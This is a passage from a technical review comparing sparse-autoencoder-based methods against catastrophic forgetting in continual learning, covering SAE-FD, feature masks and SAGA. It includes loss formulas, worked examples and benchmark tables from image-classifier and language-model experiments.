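Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost or Hidden?* that more of the old information could be recovered. After a ResNet-18 had learned a task, they trained an SAE on its embeddings of that task's pictures and froze the SAE. They then trained the network on further tasks, embedded the old pictures again, and checked which SAE units were still active. A unit counted as active if its activation exceeded its original average on at least 5% of the pictures.

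Many units seemed to have disappeared. The team then fitted a linear map from the new embeddings back to the old ones,

$$\min_{A,b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|A h_{\text{new}} + b - h_{\text{old}}\|_2^2 ,$$

and passed the mapped embeddings through the same SAE. Many of the missing units became active again. For those that didn't, the team trained a linear classifier to predict from the new embedding whether the unit had originally been on.

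The team compared ordinary training, EWC, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and DER++, and the outcome varied with the method. LwF keeps the network's outputs on new pictures close to those of its earlier version. DER++ trains the network on saved old pictures and on the class scores it once gave them. With two tasks of 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the linear map restored nearly all the missing units under LwF. Over ten tasks, the original units remained about as predictable under LwF but became less predictable under ordinary training and DER++.

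DER++ nevertheless had the best accuracy over the ten tasks. A method can therefore keep a network accurate while reorganising its features, and someone who had learned to interpret those features would have to start again.

Filus and colleagues found no unit that was completely lost, but their test was lenient. They counted a unit as lost only if the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was exactly zero, so a single correct detection was enough for the unit to count as retained. Accuracy did not fully recover under any method except LwF, which is better evidence that some information was lost, or at least that a linear map could not recover it.

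The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their methods differ. Masip and colleagues used a formula to build their new classifiers from a few features. Filus and colleagues fitted a map that could use any linearly available information in the embedding, which should recover more from the same network. But fitting the map requires pictures from the old task, and anyone who still has those pictures can use them to prevent the forgetting.

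### Replay

The usual way to do that is replay. The designer saves a small sample of old examples and mixes them into later training, so the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \rho\,L_{\text{saved}},$$

where $\rho$ sets the weight of the saved examples. In class-incremental learning, replay also shows the classifier old and new classes together, so that it can learn to tell them apart.

Reservoir sampling is a common way to choose the examples. It gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, even if the total number isn't known in advance. A buffer of 500 pictures covering 100 classes holds about five per class, so the network may memorise those five and still forget the rest of the class.

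A saved example can also include the network's activations at the time it was saved. Training can then penalise differences between the current activations and the saved ones. Changes in activations can be harmless, so the SAE is used to decide which differences to penalise.

### Preserving direction and strength

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-FD*, make this comparison in language models. Before the first task, they train a gated SAE on the output of the model's last MLP, turning its 4,096 numbers into 32,768 units, and then freeze the SAE. After each task, they save 200 training examples with the MLP outputs for every token, which takes about 0.8 GB.

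While the model learns the next task, every training step also runs some saved examples through the model again. The SAE encodes both the saved outputs and the new ones. If $z$ and $z'$ are the two codes and $A$ is the set of units that were active in the saved code, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{FD}} = 1 - \frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|} + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}(z'_i - z_i)^2 .$$

The first part preserves the direction of the whole code, and the second preserves the strength of the active units. The codes are the values before the final ReLU, because inactive units would otherwise provide no gradient.

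Suppose the saved code is (3, 4, 0). If the new code is (6, 8, 0), the first part of the loss is 0 because the direction is unchanged, and the second part is 12.5. If the new code is (3, 4, 5), the first part is 0.29 and the second is 0. Zhang and colleagues write that the loss leaves previously inactive units free for new tasks, but only the second part does. The first part still penalizes those units for becoming active on old examples.

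The weight of the extra loss changes during training to keep that loss at about 15% of the total. By the end of training, scores on earlier tasks had dropped by 0.5 points with this adjustable weight, compared with 2.4 points with a fixed one.

The main test was TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes detecting opinions in Chinese, completing code, answering science questions and simplifying German text. With this method, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 52.7% at the end of the sequence. The best published competitor, GORP, which restricts the directions of training updates, reached 50.4%. EWC reached 42.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA 34.3%. The team also reports gains over published methods on Vicuna and Mistral, two other language models with seven billion parameters. But most of the competing figures come from other papers with different training settings, such as only one epoch per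 task for GORP.

A better-controlled comparison replaced the SAE codes with the raw MLP outputs. On Vicuna, the average score was 53.5% with the SAE and 51.3% without it. On Mistral, the averages were 57.1% and 56.8%, but scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.5 points with the SAE and 3.3 without it. The SAE seems to help, though the gain in average score is modest. On LLaMA-2, changing the target share of the extra loss moved the average between 51.5% and 54.4%.

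### Masks for the features a task uses

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) try to protect features without saving old examples. They use frozen SAEs, each with 16,384 units, on three layers of the language model Gemma-2 9B.

Before training on a task, the team runs its examples through the original model and records each unit's average activation, scaled so that the highest is 1. Units with similar decoder directions probably have related effects, so each unit also receives part of the scores of its ten nearest neighbours. If $r_i$ is the scaled activation and $N(i)$ the set of neighbours, the mask is

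$$m_i = \min\left(1,\; r_i + \sum_{j\in N(i)} \max(0, \cos(d_i, d_j))\, r_j\right).$$

If a unit has an activation of 0.1, and its only relevant neighbour has an activation of 1 and a similarity of 0.6 to it, the unit gets a mask value of 0.7.

During training, the team measures each unit's drift $\delta_i$, the average absolute difference between its activations in the current model and in the original one. Two penalties then apply, averaged over the $F$ units in each SAE:

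$$L_{\text{protect}} = \frac1F\sum_i (1 - m_i)\max(0,\,\delta_i - \varepsilon_s)^2, \qquad L_{\text{guide}} = \frac1F\sum_i \max(0,\,\varepsilon_p m_i - \delta_i)^2 .$$

The first sum discourages units that the task doesn't use from drifting by more than $\varepsilon_s$. The second encourages units that the task does use to drift by at least $\varepsilon_p m_i$, because a model that didn't change would avoid forgetting but couldn't learn anything new. With $\varepsilon_s = 0.1$, an unused unit that drifts by 0.05 adds nothing to the first sum, and one that drifts by 0.3 adds 0.04.

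In an ablation with one training run per version, the average final score on TRACE was 0.35 with neither penalty, 0.39 with only the second, 0.48 with only the first, and 0.54 with both.

The mask takes up 197 KB per task, while EWC needs 6.5 GB for a copy of the trainable weights and their importance. However, the method doesn't identify which units earlier tasks used, so it protects every unit that the current task doesn't need. This leaves units shared by an old task and the new one unprotected, and those units are most at risk according to Masip and colleagues' analysis. The method also measures drift on the new task's text, so a protected unit could still behave differently on old text.

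A second version addresses both problems by saving the activations of 200 training sequences per task, which takes 1.4 GB. On these sequences, the protect penalty applies to every unit and allows each to vary by up to one standard deviation. The penalty uses the values before the JumpReLU step, which show when an inactive unit is close to becoming active.

Ning and colleagues ran both versions on TRACE and on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. They also reran SAE-FD and O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small set of trainable weights in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. The table shows average final scores over three training runs.

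| Method | TRACE, Gemma | MedCL, Gemma | TRACE, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.556 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.564 |
| Masks only | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.575 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| Masks with saved activations | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.509 | 0.602 |

The masks alone beat EWC in all three columns, but the lead on TRACE with Gemma was within the variation between runs. The version with saved activations performed about as well as SAE-FD on TRACE and much better on MedCL, and each training step took a third as long.

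In Ning and colleagues' comparison, O-LoRA, which uses no SAE, did best on TRACE with Gemma by a wide margin. It had trailed SAE-FD by ten points in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but they took its score from earlier work. Ning and colleagues trained O-LoRA themselves under matched conditions, so their comparison is more trustworthy. However, they used different models from Zhang and colleagues, and O-LoRA did worse on MedCL than both SAE methods with saved activations.

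### SAGA

Faber and colleagues (October 2026) use the SAE only briefly, in image classifiers. Their method, Sparse Autoencoder Geometric Anchoring (SAGA), uses it to find the directions in which a saved image's embedding shouldn't move.

At the end of each task, the team records the embeddings of the 500 pictures in the replay buffer and trains a new Top-K SAE on them, with 256 units of which 16 are active. For each picture, they then compute the encoder's Jacobian $J$, a table of how much each number in the code changes when each number in the embedding changes slightly. Inactive units don't respond to a tiny change, so $J$ consists of the encoder matrix's rows for the 16 active units.

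A singular value decomposition turns $J$ into perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ in the embedding, with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$ that show how much a move in each direction changes the code. The team saves the strongest $r$ directions, along with the picture and its embedding $h_{\text{old}}$, and deletes the SAE. When the network learns later tasks, the penalty for that picture is

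$$\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\delta)^2, \qquad \delta = h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} .$$

In the main experiments $r$ is 16, so SAGA keeps every direction that affects the active units. The penalty is then the average squared change in those units' raw values. The vision transformer's embedding has 768 numbers, so the picture's embedding can change in the other 752 dimensions without affecting the penalty.

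In the zebra example from the start of the report, the embedding was (2, 1, −1) and the active units were stripes, with the row (1, 1, 0), and hooves, with the row (1, 0, 0). If later training moves the embedding by (0.5, 0, 0), both raw values rise by 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. If it moves the embedding by (0, 0, 5), neither raw value changes and the penalty is zero.

But that second move raises water to 4 and whiskers to 5, so they replace stripes and hooves as the active units. A penalty that directly compared the old and new codes would be 54. SAGA does not penalize such changes because its penalty covers only the units that were active before. This gives the network more freedom to learn, but it may also allow a change that matters.

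The full method adds ordinary replay on the most recent saved pictures and keeps the penalties from every earlier task, which the team calls history. The team tested it on class-incremental sequences of ten tasks. In three of the tests they adapted a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and in two they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ER is plain replay, and ER-ACE is replay with a modified classification loss.

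| Method | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CUB-200, pretrained | ImageNet-R, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | Tiny-ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| ER | 45.6% | 64.2% | 52.9% | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| ER-ACE | 63.9% | 56.9% | 57.1% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| DER++ | 57.2% | 68.9% | 58.4% | 36.3% | 29.9% |
| Matching SAE codes | 78.5% | 72.8% | 59.0% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
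| SAGA | 76.0% | 73.7% | 61.6% | 28.5% | 28.3% |

On the pretrained network, SAGA beat every conventional method. Its lead over the best of them was about 12 points on CIFAR-100, but only about five on CUB-200 and three on ImageNet-R. When the network was trained from scratch, SAGA beat plain replay but not the best conventional methods, although it had the least forgetting on Tiny-ImageNet. Preserving embeddings may be less useful when the early embeddings are poor, but the two groups of tests also differ in architecture and data.

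The method that matches SAE codes uses the same replay and history but penalises the squared difference between the old and new codes. It did better than SAGA on the pretrained CIFAR-100 test (78.48% against 76.01%) and worse on the other four. The two penalties are scaled differently, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better at equal strength.

SAGA had more memory than the conventional methods it was compared with. All the replay methods had a buffer of 500 pictures (5,120 for Tiny-ImageNet), but SAGA also kept a copy of the buffer from the end of each task. By the tenth task on CIFAR-100, it held nine copies. If the tasks were equally large, these copies would contain about $500 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \ldots + \tfrac19) \approx 1{,}400$ different pictures, nearly three times as many as the other methods had.

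Without the older copies, SAGA scored 72.3% on CIFAR-100, 66.9% on CUB-200 and 53.7% on ImageNet-R. It trailed DER++ on CUB-200 and ImageNet-R, so its lead on those two datasets depends on the extra memory. Faber and colleagues acknowledge that the methods didn't have equal memory, and they didn't test the conventional methods with larger buffers. SAGA also took six to seven times as long to train as a network without protection against forgetting.

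### Whether the features need to mean anything

Faber and colleagues also ran a control to separate the SAE's contribution from the rest of the method. They kept the replay and history but replaced the SAE's directions with random ones, the main directions of variation in the embeddings (PCA), or the directions that the classifier's weights use most. For this comparison, they gave all the penalties the same total strength.

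| Protected directions | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.7% | 70.7% | 61.1% |
| PCA | 75.0% | 71.6% | 61.4% |
| Classifier weights | 77.3% | 67.3% | 56.7% |
| SAE | 76.1% | 72.6% | 61.4% |

Random directions beat the best conventional method on all three datasets. They account for about two thirds of the gain on CIFAR-100, half on CUB-200 and nine tenths on ImageNet-R. The SAE adds some further gain on the first two, but PCA, which is not designed to find separate concepts, comes within about a point of the SAE on all three.

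There is also little reason to expect readable features from an SAE this small. It has 256 units for a 768-dimensional embedding, whereas researchers who want to separate mixed features normally use more units than the embedding has dimensions. The team tried dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 units on the 512-dimensional embedding of the ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. The smallest scored 28.5%, the largest 28.1%, and those in between 25–28%. If SAGA worked by protecting individual concepts, a dictionary large enough to separate more of them should have helped. Faber and colleagues don't assume that the protected directions correspond to concepts, and SAGA's success is not evidence that they do.

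The language-model studies come closer to testing the link, because their motivation depends on it. Both argue that ordinary weights and activations mix many concepts, so protecting one concept also restricts others, and that SAE features allow more precise protection. Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the penalty works better when applied to the SAE's code than to raw MLP outputs. But the code also has eight times as many numbers and weights them differently, so the comparison can't show that the advantage comes from the features being meaningful.

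Ning and colleagues tested precision more directly. For several pairs of tasks, they took the 5% of SAE units most active on each task and the 5% of ordinary MLP units whose weights were most important to it. They then trained a classifier to predict which of the two tasks a unit belonged to from its output direction. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 to 0.88 for SAE units and 0.50, the same as guessing, for MLP units.

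They also estimated how much protecting one task's units would restrict another task's features. Protecting ordinary units would restrict the other task's features 91–96% as much as the protected task's own, compared with 43–61% for SAE units. This fits their EWC experiments, in which a penalty strong enough to prevent nearly all forgetting also kept the model from learning new tasks well.

These tests show that the selected SAE units are more task-specific, which is a weaker property than having a meaning a person can recognise. The selection method may explain part of the difference, because the team chose SAE units by activation and ordinary units by the importance of their weights. Units with random directions might also do well if chosen by activation, since those most active on German news would tend to point towards the model's typical activations for German news. Neither study's main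 experiments include a random dictionary, which would test this.

To test directly whether the features' meaning matters, researchers could take features whose meaning people have already checked, protect those whose labels relate to the old tasks, and compare the result with protecting equally active features that nobody can label. If meaning matters, protecting the labeled features should preserve more performance on the old tasks or leave more room to learn new ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the features' interpretability to choose which to protect, but leave that to future work.
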